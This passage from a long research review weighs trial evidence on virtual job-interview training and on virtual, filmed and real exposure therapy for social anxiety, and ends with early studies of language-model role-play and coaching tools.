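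Over nine months, 23 people in the VR-JIT group (43 per cent) and 10 in the other group (28 per cent) found a competitive job. This intent-to-treat result counts everyone in their assigned group, including six people who never attended a VR-JIT session. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned for 160 participants, but recruitment was slow and the pandemic then stopped it, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit of this size.

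The researchers then split the sample by how long people had been looking. Among clients who had already spent at least 90 days in IPS without finding a job, or had found one and lost it within 90 days, 13 of 25 in the VR-JIT group got work, compared with 4 of 21 in the other group. Among newer clients, the VR-JIT group did worse, with 10 of 29 getting work compared with 6 of 15. Perhaps poor interviewing was holding back more of the clients who had been looking longer, while many newer clients would have found jobs anyway. But the researchers had not predicted this pattern, and splitting a small sample after the fact often produces patterns that don't recur. They say the finding needs replication.

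VR-JIT did improve interviewing. Blinded raters scored role-played interviews from 8 to 40. The VR-JIT group's average rose from 25.6 to 27.4, while the other group's barely changed. The effect size was 0.33, smaller than the gains in the school trial. Confidence rose and anxiety fell by similar amounts.

The trial also allows a rough comparison between the software and a human practice partner. Of the people who practised only with VR-JIT, 40 per cent found work, the same proportion as among those who practised only with their specialist. The figure was 56 per cent for the nine people who did both and 24 per cent for those who did neither. People were not randomly assigned to these four groups, and more motivated clients may simply have practised more.

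### Two prisons in Michigan

The prison trial took place in the Vocational Villages, residential units where prisoners train full time in trades such as welding and masonry before release. *A pragmatic randomized controlled trial of virtual reality job interview training* (2025) reports on 101 men, 66 of whom used VR-JIT in addition to the usual training. "Pragmatic" means that the researchers tested the program under working conditions, with prison instructors running the sessions despite lockdowns, staff shortages and laptops with flat batteries.

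Within six months of release, 82.3 per cent of the VR-JIT group and 73.5 per cent of the other group had found a job, again not a reliable difference. Those figures come from the results section of Smith's final report, but the discussion section gives 80.6 and 67.6 per cent. In both sets of figures, most men found work without VR-JIT, which left little room for improvement. Two men in the VR-JIT group and none in the other were arrested again, too few to compare.

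In the interview test, a member of the research team asked the men 14 standard questions and at least four more drawn at random from a pool of 70, and they had to answer in their own words. Raters who did not know which group each man was in saw a larger improvement in the VR-JIT group, with an effect size of 0.60. So practice in choosing answers from a list carried over to answering a person aloud.

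### Raw counts and adjusted odds

Summaries of these trials often quote an odds ratio instead of the number of people who found work. Odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who don't. In the prison trial, 82 per cent of the VR-JIT group and 74 per cent of the other group found jobs. Those percentages correspond to 51 men with jobs and 11 without in the VR-JIT group, odds of 4.6 to 1, and to 25 with and 9 without in the other group, odds of 2.8 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a raw odds ratio of 1.7. Smith's odds ratio, adjusted for differences in the men's backgrounds, is 3.76, which a reader could easily take to mean that men in the VR-JIT group were nearly four times as likely to find work.

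| Trial and outcome | Trained | Comparison | Raw odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic adults, job or volunteer post | 8 of 15 | 2 of 8 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Autistic students, any job | 20 of 48 | 7 of 23 | 1.6 | – |
| Autistic students, competitive job | 12 of 48 | 0 of 23 | no finite value | 12.4 |
| IPS clients, competitive job | 23 of 54 | 10 of 36 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Men leaving prison, competitive job | 51 of 62 | 25 of 34 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

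The adjusted figure for autistic adults comes from the study's abstract, which Behaviorist Book Club reprints.

Adjustment can raise an odds ratio for good reasons. Random assignment in a small trial may put more people with poor prospects in the trained group, and a statistical model can correct for that. The odds ratio for each person can also be higher than the ratio for the whole group when people's prospects differ widely. Suppose half of a group has a 20 per cent chance of finding work and the other half an 80 per cent chance, and training multiplies everyone's odds by four. Their chances rise to 50 and 94 per cent, so employment in the whole group goes from 50 to 72 per cent, which is an odds ratio of 2.6. Both ratios are correct, but 4 is the effect on a person with known prospects, while 2.6 is the effect on the group.

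A model can also fit chance patterns in a small sample. The model for the prison trial used eleven predictors, but only 20 men had failed to find work, which makes its estimates unstable. In the IPS model, people with a drink or drug problem had 3.6 times the odds of finding a job, and people who coped better with daily life had lower odds. These strange results may have an explanation, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the same model's estimate for VR-JIT.

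Both trials also used one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit and so give half the p-value of the more usual two-sided tests. The adjusted results had p-values of 0.027 and 0.032. Two-sided tests would give about 0.054 and 0.064, just over the conventional limit of 0.05.

The raw counts are the safer guide to how many more people found work. In all four trials, a larger share of the trained group than of the comparison group found work, which is mildly encouraging even though most of the individual differences are unreliable. The three larger trials are consistent with a gain of around ten percentage points, but also with a much smaller one. The evidence that the training improves interviewing is considerably stronger.

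### What makes an interview easier to rehearse

An interview is short, and much of it is predictable. Most employers ask about experience, strengths and weaknesses, and they expect candidates to have prepared. A rehearsed answer about teamwork counts in a candidate's favour, even though it can sound odd in a chat over lunch. The interviewer also opens the conversation, chooses the topics and ends it, so the candidate doesn't have to. Molly's interviews share all these features, and skills generally carry over better when practice resembles the real situation.

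Whether someone got a job is also unusually easy to check. An employer who offers a job has no stake in the study, unlike a parent filling in a questionnaire about a child's progress. The prison researchers could use parole records based on pay stubs, and the IPS researchers required at least two sources to confirm each job. By contrast, *Exploring Vocational Training Interventions for Adults With Autism Spectrum Disorders* points out that reviews of job training for autistic adults have found that studies often fail to report generalisation.

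Counting jobs doesn't show how the training helped. People may have interviewed better, or they may have felt less afraid and applied for more jobs. Smith planned to test whether better interviewing explained the extra jobs in the prison trial, but put off the analysis because the sample was too small.

An interview is also only one obstacle to employment, and some programmes avoid it. A version of Project SEARCH for autistic students places them in hospital internships during their last year of school. In the largest of three trials that Shenk and colleagues reviewed, 73 per cent of interns had a competitive job a year after graduating, compared with 17 per cent of the control group. Two thirds of the control group had dropped out by then, so the true difference is uncertain, but it may well be larger than anything interview practice achieves. The programme also takes much more time, at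 35 hours a week for nine months, compared with a few hours for simulator practice.

### From interviews to friendship

Making a friend is harder to rehearse than interviewing for a job. It takes many meetings, nobody sets the questions, and either person can lose interest without giving a reason, even after a good first conversation. Someone also has to suggest meeting again, which an interview candidate never has to do.

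The IPS trial directly tested whether interview practice improves other conversations. Before and after the training, participants did two three-minute role-plays with a stranger, who played a new neighbour in one and a landlord in the other. Blind raters scored how interested and focused the participants seemed, among other qualities. Although the VR-JIT group had just become better at interviews, it improved no more than the others in the role-plays, with an effect size of −0.08. These were staged conversations with a cooperative partner, which are far easier than making a friend. *An RCT of Virtual Reality Job Interview Training* relates this result to earlier findings that social skills training improves the areas it targets but carries over little to others.

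Smith's team has since turned to everyday conversation at work, with a separate program called WorkChat. *Enhancing pre-employment transition services*, by Smith, Sherwood and colleagues, sets out the plan for a randomised trial of WorkChat with autistic young people. Talking with colleagues is closer to friendship than answering a hiring manager is, but colleagues have a setting and a task in common, which new acquaintances outside work may not. A job could also lead to friendships by putting someone among the same people every day, but the interview trials did not report friendships as an outcome.

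## The Amsterdam trial of virtual and real conversations for social anxiety

Noora and the interview simulators mainly teach people what to say. People held back by fear are usually treated with exposure, and virtual people are a convenient way to provide it. *Exposure to virtual social interactions in the treatment of social anxiety disorder* (Kampmann, Emmelkamp and colleagues, 2016) compared virtual conversations with in vivo exposure, which means facing real situations and people. Both reduced social anxiety, but in vivo exposure helped about twice as much. Other trials have found no difference, or an advantage for virtual exposure.

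### How exposure reduces fear

The therapist and patient first list the situations the patient fears. In an example from *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, meeting two or three friends is near the bottom of the list and giving a public talk is at the top. The patient then stays in each situation instead of escaping.

One explanation for why this helps is habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition. If that is right, the patient only needs to spend enough time in conversation for the fear to fade. But habituation explains little of what happens in treatment, according to *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, and it doesn't account well for fear that returns later.

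The other explanation is that exposure proves a specific prediction wrong. *Exposure Therapy With Personalized Real-Time Arousal Detection and Feedback* gives the example "people make fun of me when I stumble in speech". A patient who believes this can stumble on purpose and see whether anyone laughs. If nobody does, the patient forms a new memory of safety, which competes with the old fear but doesn't erase it. The new memory may be tied to the place where it formed, so someone who has stopped fearing the receptionist at the clinic may still fear the one at work. Therapists therefore try to vary the setting.

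The Association for Psychological Science's *Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations* describes research by Pittig and colleagues, who measured how much patients changed their predictions after things went better than expected. The size of the surprise did not predict who recovered. Anxiety fell most in patients who changed their expectations, and people differed widely in how readily they did so.

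### Safety behaviours

Socially anxious people often have conversations that end without disaster, yet their fear persists, partly because of safety behaviours. These are small acts meant to prevent a feared outcome or soften its consequences. *Sub-types of safety behaviours and their effects on social anxiety disorder* gives examples such as avoiding eye contact and rehearsing sentences before saying them. If the conversation goes well, the person credits the precaution ("they didn't laugh because I had prepared") and is just as afraid of the next one.

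Some of these safety behaviours also make the conversation worse. *Understanding Social Anxiety Disorder in Adolescents and Improving Treatment Outcomes* separates avoidance, such as speaking little or looking away, from attempts to make a good impression, such as preparing topics. Both seem to keep the anxiety going, but only avoidance was associated with worse ratings from conversation partners, probably because it makes a frightened person look unfriendly. According to *The relationship between three subtypes of safety behaviors and social anxiety*, safety behaviours can also lead people to leave before their anxiety has time to fall, and to brood afterwards over how they came across.

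Rehearsing is itself on the list, which complicates the use of rehearsal agents. Ten practice runs may be what someone needs if they don't know how to decline an invitation. But a person who already knows how, and still won't do it without ten practice runs, may be learning that conversations are safe only after preparation.

### What a simulated person can disprove

Someone who avoids returning clothes to a shop may predict, "I'll panic and run out." Practising with a virtual shop assistant can disprove this, because the prediction is about the customer's own behaviour. The customer can also learn that arguing with a rude assistant is unpleasant but bearable.

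A patient who fears "She'll think I'm an idiot" can learn little about the staff of a real shop from a virtual assistant, because the virtual assistant has no opinion of the customer and is friendly only if someone set her to be. Kampmann and colleagues point out that patients can also dismiss the exercise by telling themselves that the virtual world isn't real and so there is nothing to fear, which works much like a safety behaviour.

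So we might expect virtual exposure to reduce fear and avoidance more than it reduces worry about what other people think, and the Amsterdam trial measured both kinds of outcome.

### Conversations steered from behind a mirror

The researchers randomly assigned 60 adults with social anxiety disorder, whose average age was 37, to virtual exposure, real exposure or a waiting list, with 20 in each group. Treatment consisted of ten 90-minute sessions, two a week. In the first two, the therapist explained the method and drew up a list of feared situations with the patient. The next seven each included an hour of exposure, and the last covered preventing relapse.

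For virtual exposure, the participant wore a headset in one room while the therapist watched through a one-way mirror from another and spoke over an intercom. There were seven kinds of situation:

- giving a talk and taking questions
- talking to a stranger
- buying clothes and returning them
- a job interview
- an interview with journalists
- dinner with a friend
- a blind date

Participants spoke aloud to a virtual person whose answers the therapist controlled. The dialogues were partly scripted, with room for different replies to different participants. The therapist could make the character friendly or unfriendly, choose a more personal topic, and change the character's gaze and posture. The characters had no facial expressions, so their faces could not show the boredom or contempt that a participant might fear seeing.

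The real-exposure group went to supermarkets, cafés and underground stations near the university clinic. If a feared situation could not be arranged there, such as one at work, the participant could go to the real place and talk to the therapist by phone before and after.

Both treatments left out cognitive therapy, in which patient and therapist examine anxious beliefs directly. They also left out homework, because the virtual equipment could not leave the laboratory. To keep the comparison fair, therapists were not to encourage either group to practise between sessions.

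### The results, and where 0.55 comes from

The main measure was the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire on fear and avoidance in 24 social situations. A second questionnaire measured fear of negative evaluation, the worry about being judged badly. In a behavioural test, participants had two minutes to prepare a speech on a subject such as nuclear power or euthanasia, then spoke for up to five minutes to a camera and a two-person jury.

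| Average score | Virtual | Real | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety, before | 73.00 | 69.15 | 64.35 |
| Social anxiety, after | 55.74 | 39.22 | 58.00 |
| Social anxiety, three months later | 57.89 | 29.92 | – |
| Fear of negative evaluation, before | 41.05 | 38.50 | 37.40 |
| Fear of negative evaluation, after | 36.05 | 24.72 | 36.44 |
| Fear of negative evaluation, three months later | 34.67 | 20.00 | – |
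| Speaking time in seconds, before | 219.94 | 222.21 | 252.84 |
| Speaking time in seconds, after | 248.39 | 269.88 | 224.33 |

Social anxiety fell by an average of 17.26 points in the virtual group and 6.35 on the waiting list, a difference of 10.91 points. The effect size, d, is this difference divided by the two groups' combined standard deviation before treatment, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The standard deviation was 17.25 in the virtual group and 21.87 on the waiting list. Squaring these, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives 19.70, so d = 0.55, a moderate effect. The same calculation for real exposure gives d = 1.14.

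The average scores also show a weakness in the 0.55 figure, because the virtual group started almost nine points above the waiting list and finished only two points below it. Some of its improvement may be the usual drift of high scores back towards the average. This is less of a problem for real exposure, as that group finished nearly 19 points below the waiting list.

Fear of negative evaluation fell reliably only with real exposure (d = 1.60). The effect of virtual exposure (d = 0.47) was too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. Virtual conversation may still have helped a little, but real exposure reduced the fear reliably more. This fits the idea that a virtual person is poor evidence about other people's opinions.

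Speaking time rose in both treatment groups compared with the waiting list, by 0.56 with virtual exposure and 0.77 with real exposure, and the two treatments did not differ reliably. Half of the virtual group's advantage came from a decline in the waiting-list group, which spoke for 28 seconds less than before, while the virtual group spoke for 28 seconds longer. Two judges also rated how well people spoke, without knowing which treatment a speaker had received or whether a speech came before or after it. On these ratings, only the real-exposure group improved reliably more than the waiting-list group.

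Three months later the gap in social anxiety had grown. The real-exposure group had continued to improve, perhaps because people who have learned to talk to strangers in cafés keep getting chances to practise. The virtual group had changed little. Kampmann and colleagues write that only the virtual group's reduction in stress was still significant, but their analysis at this point compared the two treatments and did not test whether the virtual group had improved since the start. On average its members still scored about 15 points lower than before treatment.

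The least encouraging result for virtual exposure was the number of people who clearly improved, meaning that their score on either questionnaire changed by more than measurement error could explain. In the virtual group, 9 of 19 people improved this much, compared with 14 of 18 in the real-exposure group and 9 of 18 on the waiting list. The counts are too small to show a statistically reliable difference between the groups, but virtual exposure did no better than waiting on this measure.

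### What the trial leaves open

With 20 people per group, the trial could detect large differences but easily miss moderate ones. The researchers had wanted 22 per group just to compare each treatment with the waiting list. Participants knew which treatment they had received, so their expectations could also have affected their questionnaire answers.

The speech puts the trial at level 3 of the transfer ladder, because the jury were real people. But a speech is an odd test of a treatment built around conversation, because nobody interrupts or asks questions. Someone who can speak to a jury for five minutes may still be unable to chat to a neighbour. The researchers chose a speech because public speaking is the most common social fear, and they allowed at most two sessions of presentation practice so that the treatment would not just rehearse the test. Evidence about everyday life comes only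 from the questionnaires.

The trial left out homework, which made the comparison cleaner but the treatment less realistic. A therapist would normally follow a virtual conversation in a shop with a visit to a real one, and that visit may be what carries the gain over to real people. Because the trial tested virtual conversation on its own, it is less useful as a guide to ordinary therapy but more useful for judging software that people use without planning to practise elsewhere.

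The real-exposure group also had a greater variety of situations, chosen to match each person's fears. Someone afraid of speaking up at work could practise at work, while a participant in the virtual group had to use the closest of seven scenarios. This better fit may explain some of the advantage of real exposure.

### Two trials with cognitive therapy

The first randomised comparison of virtual and real exposure for social anxiety disorder had found no difference. Anderson, Price and colleagues (2013), in *Virtual reality exposure therapy for social anxiety disorder*, assigned 97 people whose main fear was public speaking to eight sessions of either individual therapy with virtual exposure or group therapy with real exposure, or to a waiting list.

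The trial's registration, Georgia State University's *Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for the Treatment of Social Phobia*, describes the exercises. Participants in the virtual group spoke to virtual audiences of about five people in a conference room, 35 in a classroom or more than 100 in an auditorium. The therapist could make the audience look interested, bored or hostile, set off a mobile phone, or ask questions through a virtual listener. In group therapy, participants gave speeches to up to four other patients, who gave them positive feedback. Both treatments included cognitive techniques and homework, such as keeping a daily record of social situations.

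The two treatments did not differ on any measure, and a year later participants were still better than before treatment. Compared with the waiting list, virtual exposure improved everything except fear of negative evaluation, which is also where it fell short in Amsterdam. Anderson, Edwards and Goodnight (2016) followed up 28 participants about six years after treatment in *Virtual Reality and Exposure Group Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder*. *Long-term Outcomes* (Edwards, 2014), the dissertation on this follow-up, reported no significant loss of the gains. However, most of the original participants were missing from the follow-up, and those who came back may have been the ones who did well.

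The result most favourable to virtual exposure comes from Quebec. Bouchard, Dumoulin and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual reality compared with in vivo exposure*, assigned 59 adults with a range of social fears to cognitive behavioural therapy with virtual exposure, the same therapy with real exposure, or a waiting list. Cognitive behavioural therapy combines exposure with work on anxious beliefs. Those in therapy had 14 weekly sessions. They spent the first six mostly on their beliefs, and each later session included 20 to 30 minutes of exposure.

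The virtual scenes included unfriendly neighbours and a salesman who wouldn't accept a refusal. As in Amsterdam, the therapist triggered the characters' replies. Real exposure included wearing odd socks in public, asking strangers on a date and making unreasonable requests in shops, all of which risk the embarrassment patients fear.

Virtual exposure had the better result on the Liebowitz scale. The table gives the average fall in scores in each trial. The effect sizes for Quebec are calculated from the published averages in the same way as the 0.55.

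| Group | Amsterdam: fall in points | d | Quebec: fall in points | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual exposure | 17.3 | 0.55 | 33.3 | 1.22 |
| Real exposure | 29.9 | 1.14 | 18.9 | 0.75 |
| Waitlist | 6.4 | – | 0.3 | – |

The two trials had nearly opposite results, but the Quebec result is less secure. Scores there fell from 85.1 to 51.8 in the virtual group and from 74.9 to 56.0 in the real-exposure group, so most of virtual exposure's apparent advantage comes from its group's higher starting score. The difference was also only just significant, and the two treatments did equally well on the speech test and on fear of negative evaluation, so it is safer to conclude that virtual exposure worked about as well as real exposure than that it worked better.

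Therapists in Quebec found virtual exposure easier to deliver, rating its cost and effort at 15, compared with 24 for real exposure. Bouchard and a co-author own shares in a company that makes virtual environments, although it didn't make the ones in this trial.

### The Danish trials

Two Danish trials published in 2025 replaced computer-generated characters with 360-degree films of actors, which let viewers look around the scene through a headset. Ørskov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual reality-based exposure with 360° video as part of cognitive behavioral therapy*, randomised 51 adults to three groups. One group had ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with filmed exposure, and another had the same therapy with real exposure. The third, an active control, had five sessions of relaxation in a virtual sea with dolphins, which gave them a headset and some time with a therapist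 but no exposure.

The films showed a canteen lunch, a bus ride and a job interview. The therapist started each new scene when the participant finished speaking, so the interviewer, for example, seemed to wait for an answer. In the canteen, the software chose at random whether the colleagues were friendly, neutral or hostile.

Therapy with filmed exposure reduced social anxiety more than the dolphin condition did, and its effect did not differ reliably from that of therapy with real exposure. On an 80-point scale, the best estimate was that the filmed group did 3.6 points worse than the real-exposure group, but the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 points better to 9 points worse. The researchers had planned for 90 participants. The trial had no behavioural test. It also excluded people who reported an autism diagnosis, so its result may not apply to many of the people who use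 rehearsal agents.

The larger trial, reported in *Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Virtual Reality Exposure Versus In-Vivo Exposure* (Arnfred, Zeka and colleagues, 2025), compared filmed and real exposure in group therapy at five outpatient clinics. Of the 177 patients, 150 had social anxiety disorder and the rest had agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to leave. Patients improved by about the same amount with either kind of exposure (d = −0.03).

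The near-identical results are weak evidence about how the two kinds of exposure compare, because patients got little of either. They averaged 85 minutes of filmed exposure or 121 minutes of real exposure over the whole course, out of a planned 360. Both groups also had real-life exposure as homework. About a third of the main scores were missing at the end of treatment and almost half at follow-up.

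The clinics withdrew because patients found it distressing to wear a headset in a room full of other people and had trouble concentrating on the films. Therapists also complained that they couldn't easily expose patients to conversation, one of the things patients feared most, because the people on screen couldn't talk with them. Arnfred and colleagues suggest characters driven by language models as one solution.

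### Virtual exposure without a therapist

In all these trials a therapist ran the simulation, but most people who download a practice app will use it alone. *Pilot randomized trial of self-guided virtual reality exposure therapy* (Zainal and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a self-guided programme with 44 adults. Of these, 26 used the programme for at least four planned sessions and 18 waited. Social anxiety, fear of job interviews and general worry all fell more in the group that used the programme, with effect sizes between 0.54 and 1.11, and the gains lasted six months.

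*A self-guided virtual reality solution for social anxiety* (Lacey, Frampton and Beaglehole, 2024) reports a much larger effect for oVRcome, a phone app that adds cognitive techniques to virtual exposure. After six weeks, users' scores on the Liebowitz scale had fallen by 35.7 points, compared with 2.2 for people on the waiting list. The fall among app users was larger than the one real exposure with a therapist produced in Amsterdam. But only 81 of the 126 people in the trial completed the six-week assessment, and people who stop using an app are unlikely to be the ones it helped most. The reported effect size of 1.8 also seems to be based on the spread of the changes in score, not the spread of the starting scores, so it isn't comparable with the 0.55.

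These trials show that people can benefit without a therapist operating the software. Both measured outcomes with questionnaires, and neither compared the software with real exposure or another activity, so participants' expectation of improving may explain some of the gains.

### Why the trials disagree

*Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*, a recent review, treats the Amsterdam trial as an exception to the general finding that virtual and real exposure give comparable results. The most likely reason is that only the Amsterdam trial compared the two without cognitive therapy. A patient who gets through a virtual dinner may decide that it proves nothing. A therapist who works on beliefs can ask what the patient predicted, what happened, and what that implies about a real dinner. In Pittig's terms, the therapist helps turn a surprise into a changed expectation. Bouchard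 and colleagues also favour this explanation.

Cognitive therapy would also make the treatments look more alike even if it didn't make virtual exposure itself more effective. If most of the benefit comes from cognitive therapy, which both groups received, replacing real exposure with virtual exposure won't change the total benefit much. Emmelkamp, Meyerbröker and Morina (2020), in *Virtual Reality Therapy in Social Anxiety Disorder*, a review by two of the Amsterdam researchers and a colleague, make a similar point about the trials as a whole. The similar results in those trials show that a therapist can use virtual exposure within a course of therapy without much apparent loss, but not that a virtual conversation is worth as much as a real one.

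Cognitive therapy can't be the whole explanation, because Anderson's virtual group received it and still did not improve reliably on fear of negative evaluation. Kampmann and colleagues wonder whether their own characters' blank faces were the reason. Anderson's virtual audience did have facial expressions, though a face in an audience is easier to ignore than one across a table. The Danish films showed real faces, but there was no sign that they worked better than computer-generated characters.

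Bouchard and colleagues also suggest that the one-way mirror may have made treatment less effective. In Quebec, patients who had a better working relationship with their therapist improved more, and a therapist in another room may find that relationship harder to maintain. However, patients who are improving may come to like their therapist more, so this correlation doesn't show that the mirror did harm.

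The real-exposure groups also had different amounts of exposure, up to seven hours in Amsterdam and at most four in Quebec. That may be why real exposure did so well in Amsterdam, but it can't explain why virtual exposure did poorly there, because the virtual group also had up to seven hours. The type of fear may matter too. Anderson's participants feared audiences, which mostly sit and watch, so a computer can imitate them far more easily than it can a blind date.

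Virtual exposure might still be worthwhile if it reached people who refuse real exposure, but the evidence on this is mixed. In the trial by Ørskov and colleagues, 16 per cent dropped out of therapy with filmed exposure and 38 per cent dropped out of therapy with real exposure. In the Amsterdam trial, 25 per cent dropped out with virtual exposure and 15 per cent with real exposure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Virtual Reality Exposure‐Enhanced Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a pilot trial with 51 adolescents, also raises the question of whether a headset is necessary. Those who only imagined the feared situations during therapy improved more on average (d = 1.90 from before to after treatment) than those who faced them in virtual reality (d = 1.31).

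To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare virtual and real exposure, each with and without cognitive therapy, and test people in an unscripted conversation with a stranger. That would take far more participants than any of these trials had. Arnfred and colleagues calculated that they needed 302 people to detect a modest difference between just two treatments, but after almost five years they had recruited 177.

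## Language models in social anxiety treatment

Therapists in the Danish clinics complained that the people in their films couldn't hold a conversation. A language model can, without a therapist behind a mirror choosing its lines. Developers have used this ability in two ways. In one, the model plays the person the user is afraid of, so the exposure happens on a screen. In the other, the user faces real people as homework, and the model explains the exercises or comments on how they went. Studies of the first use are small and mostly have no comparison group. The second use has been tested in a trial with 263 participants, but the results are weaker evidence about AI than they first seem.

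### VChatter

*VChatter* (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2024) describes a web-based system that imitates a short course of exposure therapy. The system runs on GPT-4 and uses a planning agent, Agent-P, which plays a psychotherapist, and two role-playing agents, both called Agent-H.

On the first day, Agent-P asks about the user's anxiety and looks for its source. If a student dreads talking to teachers, for example, it tries to find out whether the problem is the teacher's authority or being called to the office. It then proposes a scene, a character and a task, which the user copies into text boxes to set up Agent-H. If the task looks too hard, the user can change these before copying them, for example by replacing a waiter with a classmate.

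Agent-H plays the character as an animated figure with a synthetic voice and changing facial expressions. Afterwards, the user tells Agent-P how the conversation went and gets advice for the next day. Agent-P has no record of the conversation, so if the user wrongly believes it went badly, the advice will be based on that mistake.

The course lasts six days, with one scene a day and two scenes at each of three exposure levels. Low-exposure scenes take about ten minutes and might involve ordering food from a waiter of the opposite sex. Medium-exposure scenes take about twenty minutes. High-exposure scenes take about half an hour, and the user faces both role-playing agents at once, for instance in a game of truth or dare.

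Ten university students tried the whole course. All had scored at least 60 on the Liebowitz scale, which suggests social anxiety disorder, although none had a clinical diagnosis. Their average score on a social anxiety questionnaire for adolescents fell from 57.9 to 52.2, and their ratings of how much they avoided social situations fell from 5.7 to 4.4 out of 7. Loneliness fell slightly. According to a statistical test, chance alone was unlikely to produce these changes.

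The test can't show that VChatter caused the improvements, because the study had no comparison group. High scores tend to fall anyway, and participants may want to please researchers who have built something for them. Dividing the drop of 5.7 points by the spread of the starting scores gives 0.53. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a Swedish trial of AI coaching, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) found a drop of 0.54 in people who spent four weeks on a waiting list. The questionnaires and time spans differ, but the waiting-list result shows how much scores can improve without treatment.

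The study also did not test how participants behaved with other people. One said he would probably use a tip about ordering in restaurants the next time he ate out, but this shows only an intention. A six-day study of ten people can show that users will finish the course, and it can reveal design faults. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it provides little evidence about anxiety in real situations.

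### A partner who is always kind

Eight of the ten users preferred practising with the virtual characters to practising with real people. They liked having time to think before replying and not worrying about annoying anyone. One said, "It felt like the virtual person wouldn't form a negative impression of me."

This is a problem for exposure, because such a conversation can't test a fear of making a bad impression. Extra time to compose each reply also lets users rehearse their sentences, which is a safety behaviour. Agent-P advised one user to think of strangers as robots. She found this helpful, but it may be another safety behaviour.

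In a survey of 36 people before the system was built, those who liked the idea of a virtual agent most often wanted it to be outgoing and gentle, so the designers told Agent-H to use gentle words even when playing an irritable character. One participant complained that the characters in the high-exposure scenes were too gentle and should have been harder to deal with, though others liked them as they were. Because the gentleness came from the instructions, a more capable model wouldn't necessarily be less gentle.

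Such a system might also fail to reach the most anxious people. In the survey, people with milder anxiety rated the likely benefit of a virtual agent at 6.3 out of 7, while those with anxiety scores of 60 or more rated it at 4.7. Six of the most anxious respondents had little interest in using one and said they refused any form of social interaction.

### Scripts for an imagined scene

In imaginal exposure, the patient pictures a feared situation in detail instead of entering it. For homework, patients usually write a description of the scene, record it and listen to the recording every day. Many find the writing difficult. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Imaginal ExpoBot, which writes the description for them.

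The user picks one of eight situations, such as a party, a job interview or meeting a new roommate. The chatbot asks whether anything like it has happened before, where it takes place, what the user can see, hear and smell, how other people behave, and what the user thinks and feels. After ten to fifteen exchanges, it turns the answers into a script in the second person and present tense ("You step into the lively party") and converts it to audio. The language model describes the feared people but doesn't play them, so the user never has to reply to them.

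Five therapists helped design the tool and then evaluated it in one-hour sessions. They praised its vivid detail. One thought a recording might raise a listener's anxiety slightly but keep it within the "window of tolerance", where discomfort is useful but not overwhelming. This was a professional impression, since the study didn't track users' anxiety while they listened. The therapists also noticed that the chatbot started afresh each time and didn't explore the history behind a fear.

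Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 then used it for two weeks and completed 88 exercises, most often about parties. Two said it had helped them prepare for a real event, one for meeting a roommate and the other for an interview. A third felt that it "just regurgitated what I said to it". The study had no comparison group, and its results come from usage logs and a survey at the end.

The users were also much less anxious than most people in treatment. For safety, the researchers excluded anyone with severe symptoms. The remaining participants averaged 20.3 on the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. In the researchers' table, a score of 20 or below means no social anxiety. The average in the Stockholm trial described below was 40.5.

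The therapists had advised using everyday details instead of catastrophic outcomes. That probably makes the scripts easier to listen to. But some people fear the catastrophe itself, such as a room falling silent when they speak, and a script without it may not address their fear. The study doesn't show whether listening made anyone more likely to go to a party or behave differently there.

### The missing trial of role-play

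There still seems to be no published controlled trial in which people with social anxiety practised with a language model playing another person. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET)*, a systematic review, lists some related systems. In one, ChatGPT controlled a virtual therapist who conducted the exposure. In another, designed for social anxiety, a program chose a character's replies based on keywords in the patient's speech or how long the patient spoke.

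In the closest controlled test that included a conversation with a person, participants watched a simulated conversation beforehand instead of practising one. For *Investigating "Another Me" digital twin technology*, Yamasato, Takayama and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 young adults in Japan who said they felt nervous talking to strangers. The researchers made talking avatars of half the participants from photographs, a few seconds of speech and a profile. These participants watched a video of their own avatar chatting smoothly with the avatar of someone they were about to meet, while the others watched the avatars of two strangers. Everyone then had a ten-minute video call with one of the experimenters.

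The main measure was the change in heart rate from before the call to after it. Heart rate rose by 0.8 beats a minute in the group that had seen their own avatars and fell by 2.2 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had meant to record heart rate throughout the call, but the smartwatch software failed, so they don't know how participants reacted during it. Self-rated anxiety fell by 2.1 points on an 11-point scale in the first group and 1.1 in the second, a difference that could also be due to chance.

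The study reached level 3 of the transfer ladder because the call was with a real person, but nobody rated how participants behaved during the call. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the first group had seen their partner's likeness beforehand as well as their own, and recognising a face might by itself make a call with a stranger less frightening.

### An AI coach for real exercises

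The second use of language models has better evidence. *Anna vs. Judith* randomly assigned 102 adults with social anxiety to one of two AI coaches or a waiting list. One coach offered cognitive behavioural therapy, including exposure and behavioural experiments, in which a person tests a fearful prediction by doing what they fear. The other offered psychodynamic therapy, which explores the feelings and defences thought to underlie the anxiety. Both coaches ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and users could send theirs up to 75 messages a day for four weeks.

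At the end of the four weeks, neither group was reliably less anxious than the people on the waiting list. A month later, the psychodynamic group scored 7.9 points lower than the waiting list on the Social Phobia Inventory, a reliable difference. The cognitive behavioural group scored 6.2 points lower, but that difference was not reliable. By then, 20 of the 34 people in the psychodynamic group and 23 of the 34 in the cognitive behavioural group were still answering the questionnaire, compared with 31 of the 34 on the waiting list.

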